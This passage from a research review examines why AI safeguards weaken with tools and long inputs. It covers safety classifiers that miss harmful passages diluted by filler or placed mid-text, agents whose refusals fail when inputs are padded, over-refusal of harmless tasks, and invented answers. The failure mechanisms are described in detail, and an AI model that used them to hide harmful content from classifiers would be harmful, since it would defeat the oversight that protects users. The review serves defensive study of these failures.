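This reversed 13% to 34% of the forbidden calls in four models and 90% in Gemma. In most of the reversals, the model made no call rather than making a safer one. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were forbidden.

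These results suggest that the signal affects whether a model uses a tool but has little effect on whether the call is safe. Most forbidden calls in four models remain unexplained. Gupta and colleagues suggest that refusal may also depend on other directions, or on other layers and positions in the text. In Llama, the signal did not weaken, so a weaker signal cannot explain the average difference between chat and tools.

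It is also unclear whether this is a refusal signal in every model. Removing it from chats made Command R, Mistral and Llama refuse less, as expected, but Qwen's refusal rate rose from 78% to 94% and Gemma's from 66% to 100%.

Rodríguez and colleagues also found that adding tools moved internal states along a harm direction, but no further than along typical random directions. Adding tools changes much of the prompt, so a drop along any one direction may be part of a general shift. Gupta and colleagues compared their interventions with random directions, but did not report this comparison for the drop itself.

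The models still seemed to recognise harmful requests when tools were present. Rodríguez and colleagues derived a harm direction from chats, and it distinguished harmful from benign requests in the tool setting with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. At the same measured level of harm, the models refused less often with tools than in chat. This suggests that their threshold for refusal was higher with tools, not that their estimate of harm was lower. However, the harm level is the researchers' measurement, and the models may not base their decisions on it.

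### Possible repairs

Strengthening the refusal signal is a crude fix because it can also reduce tool use on benign requests. With the strongest setting that still left Qwen's output coherent, forbidden calls fell from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, but tool use on benign requests fell from 66% to 48%. A gentler setting worked better in Mistral, where forbidden calls fell from 27% to 17% with almost no change in benign tool use.

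Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that writing text and choosing tools are partly separate processes, and that safety training has mainly shaped the text. If the processes were fully separate, more training on written refusals would not affect tool calls. Nawal and colleagues tested this in a small pilot, training each of seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 benign requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples included a tool.

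Harmful tool calls fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral Nemo, and these models still used the tool for at least 94.9% of benign requests. The other four gave no clear result. For benign requests, one used the tool less and two stopped using it. The fourth got stuck repeating parts of a tool call. The researchers trained each model only once, with the same settings for all seven, so they cannot tell whether the failures come from the models or from the training. But the three successes show that training on text can affect tool use.

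Another approach is to make refusal one of the available tools. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful AgentHarm tasks when they worked as plain tool-using agents. With a refusal tool and a separate step for reasoning about safety, they refused more than 90% of these tasks without extra training. The comparison added both at once, so it can't show whether the tool or the reasoning step caused the increase.

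## Safety classifiers reading long texts

Many developers run a safety classifier on each prompt or response, in addition to relying on the model's own refusals. These classifiers learn mostly from short texts, and most benchmarks test them on short texts too. But a user can paste in a whole document, and a reasoning model can write thousands of words before it answers. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested whether classifiers still detect a harmful passage inside a long and otherwise harmless text.

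### Separating length from dilution

Adding harmless text around a harmful passage both gives the classifier more to read and makes the passage a smaller share of the text. A 100-word passage is 39% of a 256-word text but 0.3% of a 32,768-word one.

Chen and colleagues took labelled prompts and responses from 17 safety benchmarks and placed each in text from English Wikipedia. They discarded any Wikipedia text that at least one of several classifiers labelled unsafe. They used eight total lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words, and five positions for the inserted passage, from the beginning to the end. The test has 2,200 unsafe and 1,600 safe texts at each length.

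The control texts repeat each unsafe passage until it fills the same number of words. They also get longer, but the harmful share stays at 100%.

The filler is an additive change, since the original words stay in place. It very probably preserves the correct label, because a harmful request is still harmful next to an encyclopedia article. The control may repeat a short passage hundreds of times, which gives the classifier far more evidence than a single copy and produces a text unlike anything people write. A long text with different harmful content throughout would be a better comparison.

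### Detection at each length

The study's 15 classifiers are 13 models, two of which appear with both a strict and a loose setting for borderline content. The table shows six of them with Wikipedia filler. An output is unreadable if the scoring program could not extract a verdict from it.

| Classifier | Unsafe texts detected: 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | Safe texts recognised: 256 words | 32,768 words | Unreadable at 32,768 words |
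|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 56.9% | 39.7% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% | 6.5% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 77.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 84.8% | 95.3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 92.1% | 98.3% | 0% |
| Nemotron Guard V3 | 78.1% | 36.9% | 16.9% | 86.3% | 54.1% | 36.0% |

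Averaged over all 15, detection of unsafe texts fell from 73.1% at 256 words to 23.0% at 32,768. Recognition of safe texts changed by only 1.3 points, which the paper describes as a fall but its table shows as a rise.

WildGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard were almost equally good on the shortest texts. On the longest, WildGuard detected 2 of 2,200 unsafe texts, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard detected more than two thirds. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard is larger and reasons before giving a verdict. Reasoning alone does not explain its advantage, because two other classifiers that reason, GuardReasoner and Nemotron Reasoning, lost 44 and 63 points.

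Chen and colleagues counted every unreadable output as the wrong answer, which distorts some of these scores. An unreadable output counted as a false alarm on a safe text and as a miss on an unsafe one. WildGuard had enough unreadable outputs to account for its whole apparent loss on safe texts, and its near-zero detection of unsafe texts reflects both wrong labels and unreadable outputs. If unreadable outputs were equally common on safe and unsafe texts, WildGuard labelled about 60% of the unsafe texts safe and gave no usable verdict on the other 40%. A system that blocks a text when it gets no verdict would still stop that 40%. For GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, unreadable outputs could account for almost half of the 14.8-point loss.

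The paired comparison counts each of the 13 models once, in strict mode. Detection fell from 76.0% to 25.1% with Wikipedia filler, and from 85.4% to 67.5% when the harmful passage was repeated to fill the text. The loss was about two thirds smaller with repetition, which suggests that dilution does more damage than length. This probably overstates the share due to dilution somewhat, because the repeated copies also add evidence.

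Other kinds of filler had a similar effect. In a smaller test of six classifiers, detection fell by 41 points with chat conversations around the passage, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese text. Detection also depended on the passage's position. In prompts of 16,384 words, it was 31 points higher when the passage came at either end than when it came in between. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) also moved a harmful cue within harmless filler, and several classifiers did much worse when the cue came early in a longer prompt.

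*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found a smaller effect that depended little on the amount of added text. The study added Wikipedia documents to 6,795 harmful queries, as a system that looks up information would. With five documents added, five classifiers changed their verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. A single document caused most of the changes, and going up to ten added few for most classifiers. If the added text only diluted the query, accuracy should fall more steadily as documents are added. However, these texts were much shorter than the longest in LongGuard, and their fixed layout may have helped classifiers find the query.

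The failure also doesn't affect every model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, prompted general-purpose models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks and 6.1% of attacks placed in very long prompts, many of them close to a million tokens. The cheaper Flash Lite missed 11.4% of the short attacks and 55.4% of those in long prompts.

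### How attention becomes diluted

The classifiers in LongGuard are language models, which process text in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, components that move information between tokens. When a head updates one token, it gives each token $i$ that it can read a score $e_i$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{e_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{e_j}}.$$

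It then combines information from the tokens in these proportions. The last token of the input matters most here because the classifier computes its verdict from it.

Every additional token adds a term to the softmax denominator. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that if all scores stay within a fixed range, the weight of each token must shrink roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose a harmful passage has 100 tokens and a head gives each of them 100 times the weight of a filler token. In a text of 256 tokens, the passage gets $10{,}000/(10{,}000+156)$, or 98%, of the head's attention. In a text of 32,768 tokens, it gets $10{,}000/(10{,}000+32{,}668)$, or 23%, even though each harmful token still has 100 times the weight of a filler token.

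Chen and colleagues measured the last token's attention in six classifiers, averaging over all heads and layers. Between the shortest and longest texts, attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, while attention to the filler grew.

The next step is the margin, the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe":

$$m = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}.$$

A classifier gives the verdict "unsafe" when its margin is positive and "safe" when it is negative. On unsafe texts, the average margin shrank in all six classifiers as the filler got longer.

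In texts made of repeated passages, attention to harmful text did not shrink, but this was nearly guaranteed because these texts contain no filler to draw attention away. The margins also showed no general decline, which is more informative because it shows that length alone does not push these six classifiers towards "safe".

### Correlations and interventions

Attention, margin and detection all fall as texts get longer, so they would correlate even if none affected the others. Chen and colleagues therefore computed partial correlations, which remove the part of each measure that follows the logarithm of length. Across six classifiers and eight lengths, the partial correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and detection, and 0.56 between attention and detection.

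This means a shared trend with length cannot be the only explanation, but the 48 data points come from only six models. A model with high attention to harmful passages may also have high margins for unrelated reasons, and controlling for length does not remove such differences between models. The researchers describe the correlations as consistent with their explanation and do not treat them as proof of a cause.

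Experiments that hid parts of the input provide stronger evidence. On texts of 8,192 words or more, the six classifiers detected 47.8% of unsafe passages. When the researchers hid everything except the passage and the classifier's own instructions, detection rose to 70.2%. When they left the same amount of random filler visible instead of the passage, detection fell to 24.0%. Shortening the input therefore helps only if the harmful part remains. The 24.0% is odd because the passage was supposed to be hidden. Either the classifiers raised false alarms on the filler, or traces of the passage remained in the representations of other tokens.

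The 47.8% is also too high to be consistent with the main results, in which the same six classifiers averaged 53% at 4,096 words, 40% at 16,384 and 29% at 32,768. This experiment probably used a different scoring method for the verdicts or a different sample.

Another intervention changed attention directly. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) had found that fewer than 5% of a model's attention heads are mainly responsible for retrieving information from a long text, and that the model fails to retrieve it without them. Chen and colleagues looked for similar heads in the classifiers by comparing the attention per harmful token with the attention per filler token. The 5% of heads that directed the most attention to the passage accounted for 28% to 52% of all the attention it received from the last token. Comparisons with the original language models suggest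 that safety training mostly strengthened heads that already attended more to relevant text.

They then multiplied the selected heads' attention to the harmful passage by 2, 4 or 8, which raised detection by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively. The same change in randomly chosen heads lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The selected heads therefore affect the verdict, but even an eightfold increase recovered less than a third as much detection as hiding the filler. The intervention changed only the last token's attention. Earlier layers may already have mixed the passage with the filler, which would limit how much the intervention can recover.

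### Checking in chunks and sharpening attention

The simpler of the two repairs splits a text into chunks of 64 to 512 words and runs the classifier on each. If the classifier labels any chunk unsafe, the whole text counts as unsafe. A 100-word passage that was 0.3% of the full text can then make up 39% of a 256-word chunk.

The other repair sharpens the selected attention heads by dividing their scores by a temperature $\tau$ below 1. At $\tau = 0.5$, a token that had 10 times the weight of another now has 100 times its weight. Unlike the amplification experiment, this repair does not require knowing where the harmful passage is. It works only if the harmful tokens still have the highest scores, because sharpening shifts weight to the highest-scoring tokens even when they are the wrong ones.

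In both cases the classifier first reads the text normally. If it judges the text "unsafe", that verdict is final. Otherwise it applies the repair, with settings that depend on the text's length and on whether it is a prompt or a response. Chen and colleagues chose the settings using 70% of the passages and tested them on the rest and on four other collections. The table gives averages across six classifiers, with F1 calculated for unsafe texts.

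| Measure | No repair | Chunks | Sharpened heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, passages in Wikipedia text | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| F1, long responses (Qwen3Guard test) | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| F1, long responses (ReasoningShield test) | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |
| Detection, many-shot attack prompts | 73.6% | 100% | 79.8% |
| Detection, attacks in harmless text | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| False alarms, passages in Wikipedia text | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
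| Processing at 32,768 words, relative to one reading | 1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Chunking raised the five detection and F1 scores by 21.8 points on average, and sharpening raised them by 12.6. The gains varied widely, with chunking adding 40 points for Nemotron Guard V3 and nothing for PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust. Some of the gain comes from fixing unreadable outputs. On the many-shot prompts, one classifier's score rose from 10.6% to 100%, but 88% of its original outputs had been unreadable. This classifier alone accounts for more than half of the average gain on that test.

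The main cost of chunking is false alarms, since every harmless chunk is another chance for a mistake. If each chunk has probability $q$ of a false alarm and mistakes are independent, a harmless text of $N$ chunks has probability

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

of at least one. With $q = 0.5\%$ and 128 chunks, that is 47%. The measured rate for 128 chunks of 256 words was 45.4%, and for 512 chunks of 64 words it was 75.5%. Ordinary documents might do worse, because the researchers had already removed filler that classifiers found suspicious. For comparison, Kramár and colleagues, who were preparing a system for Google's Gemini, gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks.

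Chunking can also miss harm that no single chunk contains. A request may be harmful only when combined with a detail given thousands of words earlier, or a boundary may split a passage into two parts that each look harmless. Chunking can also cause false alarms, when a chunk quotes something harmful and the explanation for quoting it is elsewhere. The benchmark has few such cases, since its passages are short and mostly make sense on their own. Overlapping the chunks reduces the boundary problem but does not help when the relevant parts are far apart. *AprielGuard* (2025) used overlapping chunks to test a classifier that can read only 512 tokens, and took the highest score from any chunk as the result.

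Sharpening keeps the whole text together, so in principle it avoids this problem. But it requires access to the model's internal computations, which limits it to open models.

Probes, small classifiers that read the internal state of the model they protect, face the same trade-off. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. A probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. One that weighted the tokens by attention missed 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of long ones. A third, which used the highest attention-weighted average from any ten-token window, missed 3.0% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long ordinary prompts. Probes that used the highest single-token scores could eliminate the misses, but one of them raised false alarms on 44% of long ordinary prompts.

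Training on long texts also works. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long ordinary prompts, but its training cost 22 times as much. Chen and colleagues did not study retraining, but *AprielGuard* used it, with training texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

### Whether the shrinking margin is a calibration failure

The margin determines a classifier's confidence. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) compute the probability of "unsafe" from the two logits, which gives

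$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

A margin of 0.5 corresponds to 62%. At a margin of -1, the probability is 27%, so the classifier says "safe" with 73% confidence.

Lower confidence on long texts is not a calibration failure if harmful passages are harder to find in them. Testing calibration requires the probabilities for both safe and unsafe texts at each length. Chen and colleagues measured decisions on both but analysed margins only on unsafe texts, so their results do not give an expected calibration error.

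The decisions alone still show some miscalibration. At 32,768 words, Llama Guard 3 labelled 1,572 safe texts and 1,881 unsafe texts as "safe", so only 45.5% of these verdicts were right. A classifier that picks the likelier of two labels assigns that label a probability of at least 50%. Llama Guard 3's average confidence in its "safe" verdicts therefore exceeded their accuracy by at least 4.5 percentage points, and probably by much more.

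That result depends on the mix of texts, 58% of which were unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe, 99.1% of the classifier's "safe" verdicts would be correct at the same detection rates. A "safe" verdict with 73% confidence could then be underconfident, even though the classifier and the text had not changed.

Other studies have measured calibration directly, but only on benchmarks of ordinary length. Liu and colleagues tested nine classifiers and found that most were overconfident, with many predictions above 90% confidence. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. More recently, Lek and colleagues found an average ECE of 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 10.9% for WildGuard and 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard. They measured F1 but not calibration in their experiment with filler.

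Temperature scaling could correct the confidence but would not recover any missed passages, since it never changes a verdict. Lowering the threshold for long texts might recover some. This would work well if filler lowered the margins of safe and unsafe texts by similar amounts, so that unsafe texts still ranked higher. Some evidence points to a general shift towards "safe". Among the 11 LongGuard results with almost no unreadable outputs, recognition of safe texts rose by 7.9 points on average. She and colleagues likewise found that adding documents to harmless queries corrected more false alarms than it caused. But neither study reports how well the scores rank safe and unsafe texts at each length, so it is unclear how much a new threshold could recover.

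Studies of other shifts have found mixed results. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to estimate whether a classifier's verdict is right. On unfamiliar datasets their best ECE was 0.206, but their estimates still separated right verdicts from wrong ones well. *UniGuard* (2026) set a confidence threshold so that a classifier would decide 80% of cases by itself. On new benchmarks, the classifier decided only 34% to 42% by itself unless its training had included a calibration step. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of one reasoning classifier's scores were practically 0 or 1, which leaves almost no room for adjustment.

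## Assistants and agents given very long inputs

Unlike a safety classifier, which only labels a long text, an assistant or agent has to act on it. A long input can affect both whether a model refuses a harmful task and whether it could complete the task if it tried. A refusal rate measures only whether the model refuses, so it can change for reasons that have little to do with safety.

### Harmful tasks with padding

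Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to 44 harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark. They chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, so that failures would come from the padding rather than the task. They also tested harmless tasks.

The padding was one of four kinds, placed either before or after the real task: random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia and textbook passages on a related subject, or a list of other tasks for the model to ignore. Another language model judged whether the agent had refused, and the agent earned credit on a rubric for each step it completed. The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the task.

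| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then rose near its input limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable, but tested only up to 10,000 tokens |

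Grok has two end points because Hadeliya and colleagues give about 10% in their abstract but write in their results that the rate halved, which would leave it at about 40%. With 44 tasks, a rate of 40% has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a change of either size.

Padding after the task did more damage than padding before it, at least for GPT-4.1-nano and Grok. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models struggle to attend to instructions very far from the point where the models start to act. GPT-4.1-nano completed the most steps of harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, followed by related passages, random tokens and other tasks.

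Random tokens and fiction clearly leave the correct decision unchanged. The list of other tasks is a less clean test because some of those tasks were harmful, and a model might refuse because of them. Related passages have a similar problem, since an article about propaganda could help a model detect a disinformation task.

### Why the refusal rate misleads

Grok's refusal rate fell, but it did not do more harm. Its score on harmful tasks dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of padding, and at 200,000 tokens it could not complete even harmless tasks.

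GPT-4.1-nano seems to have become safer, since it refused more often and its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third. A rough calculation shows how much of this came from refusals. Suppose a model completes a harmful task only if it does not refuse and is able to do it, that the two are independent, and that its ability is the same as on harmless tasks. Its expected score is then

$$(1-\text{refusal rate}) \times \text{ability}.$$

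This gives 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 without padding and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 with 200,000 tokens of padding, which matches the threefold fall. The change in refusals alone would have lowered the score to 0.48, and the change in ability alone would have lowered it to 0.38, so the loss of ability probably mattered more. The two effects are hard to separate completely because a refused harmless task also counts as a failure.

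Some of the refusals may also have been unrelated to harm, a possibility that Hadeliya and colleagues raise and *Prompt Design at Scale* supports. That study tested models on harmless questions about a fictional world described in up to 512,000 tokens of text. Outright refusals rose from 0% to between 79% and 90% as the text approached a model's input limit.

Harmless control tasks can distinguish these cases. In this invented example, a model given short inputs refuses 80% of harmful tasks and completes 80% of the tasks it attempts. The other rows show three possible outcomes with long inputs.

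| Case | Harmful: refused | Harmful: completed | Harmless: refused | Harmless: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short input | 80% | 16% | 0% | 80% |
| Refusals weaken | 40% | 48% | 0% | 80% |
| Refusals weaken and ability collapses | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Model also refuses half of all other tasks at random | 90% | 8% | 50% | 40% |

The refusal rate on harmful tasks is 40% in both the second and third rows, but the model is more dangerous only in the second. The last row has the highest refusal rate, though the model has become no better at recognising harm. Grok's results are closest to the third row. GPT-5's tests on harmless tasks stopped at 10,000 tokens, so it is unclear whether its refusals at 150,000 tokens still depended on whether a task was harmful.

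A collapse in ability is also poor protection, because if a developer improves a model's handling of long inputs without improving its refusals, the result changes from the one in the third row to the one in the second.

A small share of refusals came only after the agent had made at least one tool call, by which point it might already have gathered information or taken an action. For Grok, this share grew with the amount of padding.

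### Aims that a model has to piece together

The AgentHarm tests stated the harmful task openly. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) compared openly stated aims with aims that a model could recognise only by combining information from different parts of the input. They tested 15 models on 100 harmful aims, with either no added text or 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from unrelated books. The final question was always the same.

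| Added text | Safe replies, aim stated | Safe replies, aim inferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% |

Having to infer the aim lowered the share of safe replies by 45 points before any text was added. Adding text then lowered it by another 13 points, nearly all of them within the first 16,000 tokens. When the aim was stated, adding text lowered the share by an average of 5 points, more than half of which came from Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100% to 55%.

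The average for inferred aims combines very different results.

| Model | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 60% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 71% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | 15% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 19% | 22% |

A reply counted as unsafe only if a judge gave it the highest score for fulfilling the harmful aim. Confused or incomplete answers therefore counted as safe, so a model that lost track of the information would have looked safer. This might explain the rise for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

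Fu and colleagues checked for this with harmless aims presented in the same way. GPT-OSS-20B worked out at least 95% of them at every length, but its share of safe replies on harmful aims fell from 89% to 48%. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern. These models kept their ability and became less safe, which is the reverse of Grok's result on AgentHarm.

More reasoning made replies safer. With 64,000 tokens of added text, GPT-OSS-120B gave safe replies 12% of the time at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. Without added text, the figures were 72%, 91% and 92%, so the added text lowered the safe-reply rate by 60 points at low effort and 29 at high. In GPT-OSS-20B, most unsafe replies at low effort came after reasoning that never identified the aim as harmful, and this became much rarer at high effort.

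Long inputs may weaken refusals partly by shortening this reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) found that placing 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare before mathematics problems reduced GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning from 24,180 tokens to 11,876 and its accuracy from 73.8% to 64.0%. The paper did not test harmful requests, so the link to refusals is only a hypothesis.

Two safety-training methods designed for reasoning models made a 7-billion-parameter model safer but also much more likely to refuse harmless requests. When the model had to infer the aim, the first method raised its share of safe replies from 34% to 82%, and the second raised it to 55%. In a separate test, its refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.6% to 41% with the first method and 36% with the second.

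### Newer models and accumulated tool results

An agent's input also grows as its tools return results. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, gave 11 models harmful requests about pictures, with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in and reading text. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than those in the padding tests. With tools, the share of harmful requests they failed to refuse rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude, from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT and from 27.1% to 31.4% for Gemini.

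Takehi and colleagues then looked only at requests that a model had refused when it had no tools. When the model had tools but made no calls, it almost always refused, and refusals became less common with each additional call. They think this is because tool results bury the original request, much as filler dilutes a classifier's attention. But the models chose how many calls to make. A model that recognises harm immediately may refuse without zooming in on the picture, so missing the harm may lead to more calls.

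A second experiment is more convincing because it changed the input directly. Repeating the request and the picture just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average and helped every model on every benchmark. However, the repetition may simply make the model reconsider, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length.

### Invented answers about long documents

Long inputs can also make ordinary answers less reliable. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) generated document collections from a database so that a program could check every answer. Some questions were about people or things that no document mentioned, so any specific answer to them was invented.

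Across the 26 open-weight models tested at both lengths, accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points when inputs grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3 points, GLM-4.7 lost 3.2, and one very weak model improved. Invented answers became more common in 19 of the 26 models. Roig attributes much of the accuracy loss to invented answers, but the median rise in them was only 2.7 points. Accuracy fell more on questions that required combining several documents.

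The content did not stay fixed in this test, because a longer collection contains more documents, so a question that asks for a total or a comparison can involve more facts. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (Wang, Min and Zou, 2026) has a worse version of this problem. It avoided padding by using texts of different natural lengths, but most of its short texts came from one reading test and its long ones from another, so text length was mixed up with question difficulty.

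Some models got worse suddenly as inputs grew longer. GLM-4.6 invented answers to 7% of the questions about absent things at 32,000 tokens, 14% at 128,000 and 72% at 200,000. For Qwen3-Next, the rates were 7%, 8% and 11%. But Roig's *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reported rates of 41%, 10% and 15% for Qwen3-Next in an earlier run of the same kind of test, so the exact figures depend heavily on the particular test.

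*Prompt Design at Scale* tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models, and found no invented answers to 5,760 questions about facts missing from the text. Newer models may invent fewer answers, but the questions and documents also differed from Roig's. Near their input limits, these models instead declined to answer questions whose answers were in the text.

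Instructions against guessing can cause the same fault. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports that telling ChatGPT-5-mini not to make things up led to many failures once the input exceeded 60% of the model's limit, especially when the relevant facts were in the middle or later part of the text.

Roig did not record the models' confidence, and the rate of invented answers is a poor substitute. An invented answer does resemble overconfidence, because the model answers when it should say that the information is missing. But a model that invents more answers can be better calibrated. Suppose one model invents answers to 30% of the questions about absent things, with 20% confidence in each, and another invents answers to 10%, with 99% confidence. If both are fully confident and right about the rest, their expected calibration errors are 6 and about 10 percentage points. Longer inputs could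 also make a model guess more often without changing its confidence in the guesses.

### Confidence when only the length changes

Almost no published research measures how calibration changes with input length for a fixed question. The closest test is another experiment by Rodionov and colleagues. They removed the last 64 tokens from Qwen3-32B's reasoning on problems from MATH-500, a set of mathematics questions. They then put different amounts of Shakespeare before the problem and asked the model how confident it was in the partial solution. The table shows how often it chose the highest available confidence.

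| What the model rated | No padding | 128 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly complete reasoning, in words | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% |
| Nearly complete reasoning, as a number | 85.9% | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| First half of the reasoning | 38.0% | 50.3% | 57.8% |

The reasoning was identical in each row, so its quality cannot explain the rise. Padding also made the model more likely to stop checking its work. In one comparison, the model continued from nearly complete reasoning that had originally been written with padding. It finished within 64 tokens 21% of the time with no padding and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of padding.

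However, the change in confidence is smaller than it looks. When the model stated its confidence in words, it usually chose one of the top two categories, which stood for 80% to 90% and 90% to 100%. If 28.4% of the answers moved up one category, average confidence rose by about 3 percentage points. When it gave a number, it usually chose 98 or 99, so the average rose by less than a tenth of a point.

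Higher confidence does not necessarily mean worse calibration, and Rodionov and colleagues did not compare the ratings with accuracy. A smaller model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, solved 95.2% of the MATH-500 problems without padding, so the highest category may well have been right for Qwen too. The risk is greater with hard problems, where padding lowered accuracy most. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. They did not vary length, but if length makes a task harder, it might also increase overconfidence.

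Other kinds of added text can lower confidence. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) found that models' output became more uncertain as distracting material accumulated. Accuracy also depended heavily on what the added text contained. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents and to 48.0 with passages written to mislead it. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) likewise found, in very few trials, that failures to retrieve a fact depended more on the number of similar-looking decoys than on input length.

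There is more research on the length of a model's output than on the length of its input. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), expected calibration error rose from about 0.2 near the start of a long answer to above 0.5 near the end. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) found that larger models accumulated a related kind of error at about the same rate as smaller ones. Neither result shows the effect of a longer input, because each part of a long answer is a new task and depends on the parts before it.

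### Removing the text or correcting for it

The simplest repair is to remove irrelevant text before the model finishes, though in practice someone has to know which text is irrelevant. Rodionov and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B recheck solutions it had written with 64,000 tokens of padding in its input. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when the padding stayed and to 71.8% when it was removed, close to the 72.7% the model scored when it never saw the padding. Removing the padding recovered much less for Qwen3.5-27B, whose accuracy rose from 67.8% to 69.3%, compared with 74.5% on the original problems.

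When irrelevant text can't be removed from the input, correcting the model's scores may help. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) studied questions about pictures and found that irrelevant text shifted the margin between the possible answers. On one set of questions, this lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 78.0%. Rescaling the margin and adding a constant raised it to 84.6%. Temperature scaling could not have raised accuracy, because it doesn't change which answer the model chooses. The correction requires access to the model's scores and labelled examples that contain the added text.

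## Safeguards in long conversations

A chatbot's input grows with every message, as an agent's does with every tool result. The best-known evidence that safeguards can weaken as the input grows is OpenAI's statement *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025), which cited recent cases of people who had used ChatGPT during acute crises. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

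The statement is good evidence that OpenAI had seen the problem, since the company had little reason to invent a fault in its own product. But it contains no failure rate and no estimate of how long a conversation has to be before the problem appears. It also doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of what the user and the model have already said. OpenAI added that its classifiers sometimes failed to block content because they underestimated its severity, so some failures in long conversations may come from the classifiers rather than the model's training.

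### The lawsuits

The statement appeared on the day Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of product liability and negligence against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to TIME (2025), they allege that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards on conversations about self-harm in the months before he died. If so, a change in the rules could explain some failures that might otherwise look like an effect of long conversations.

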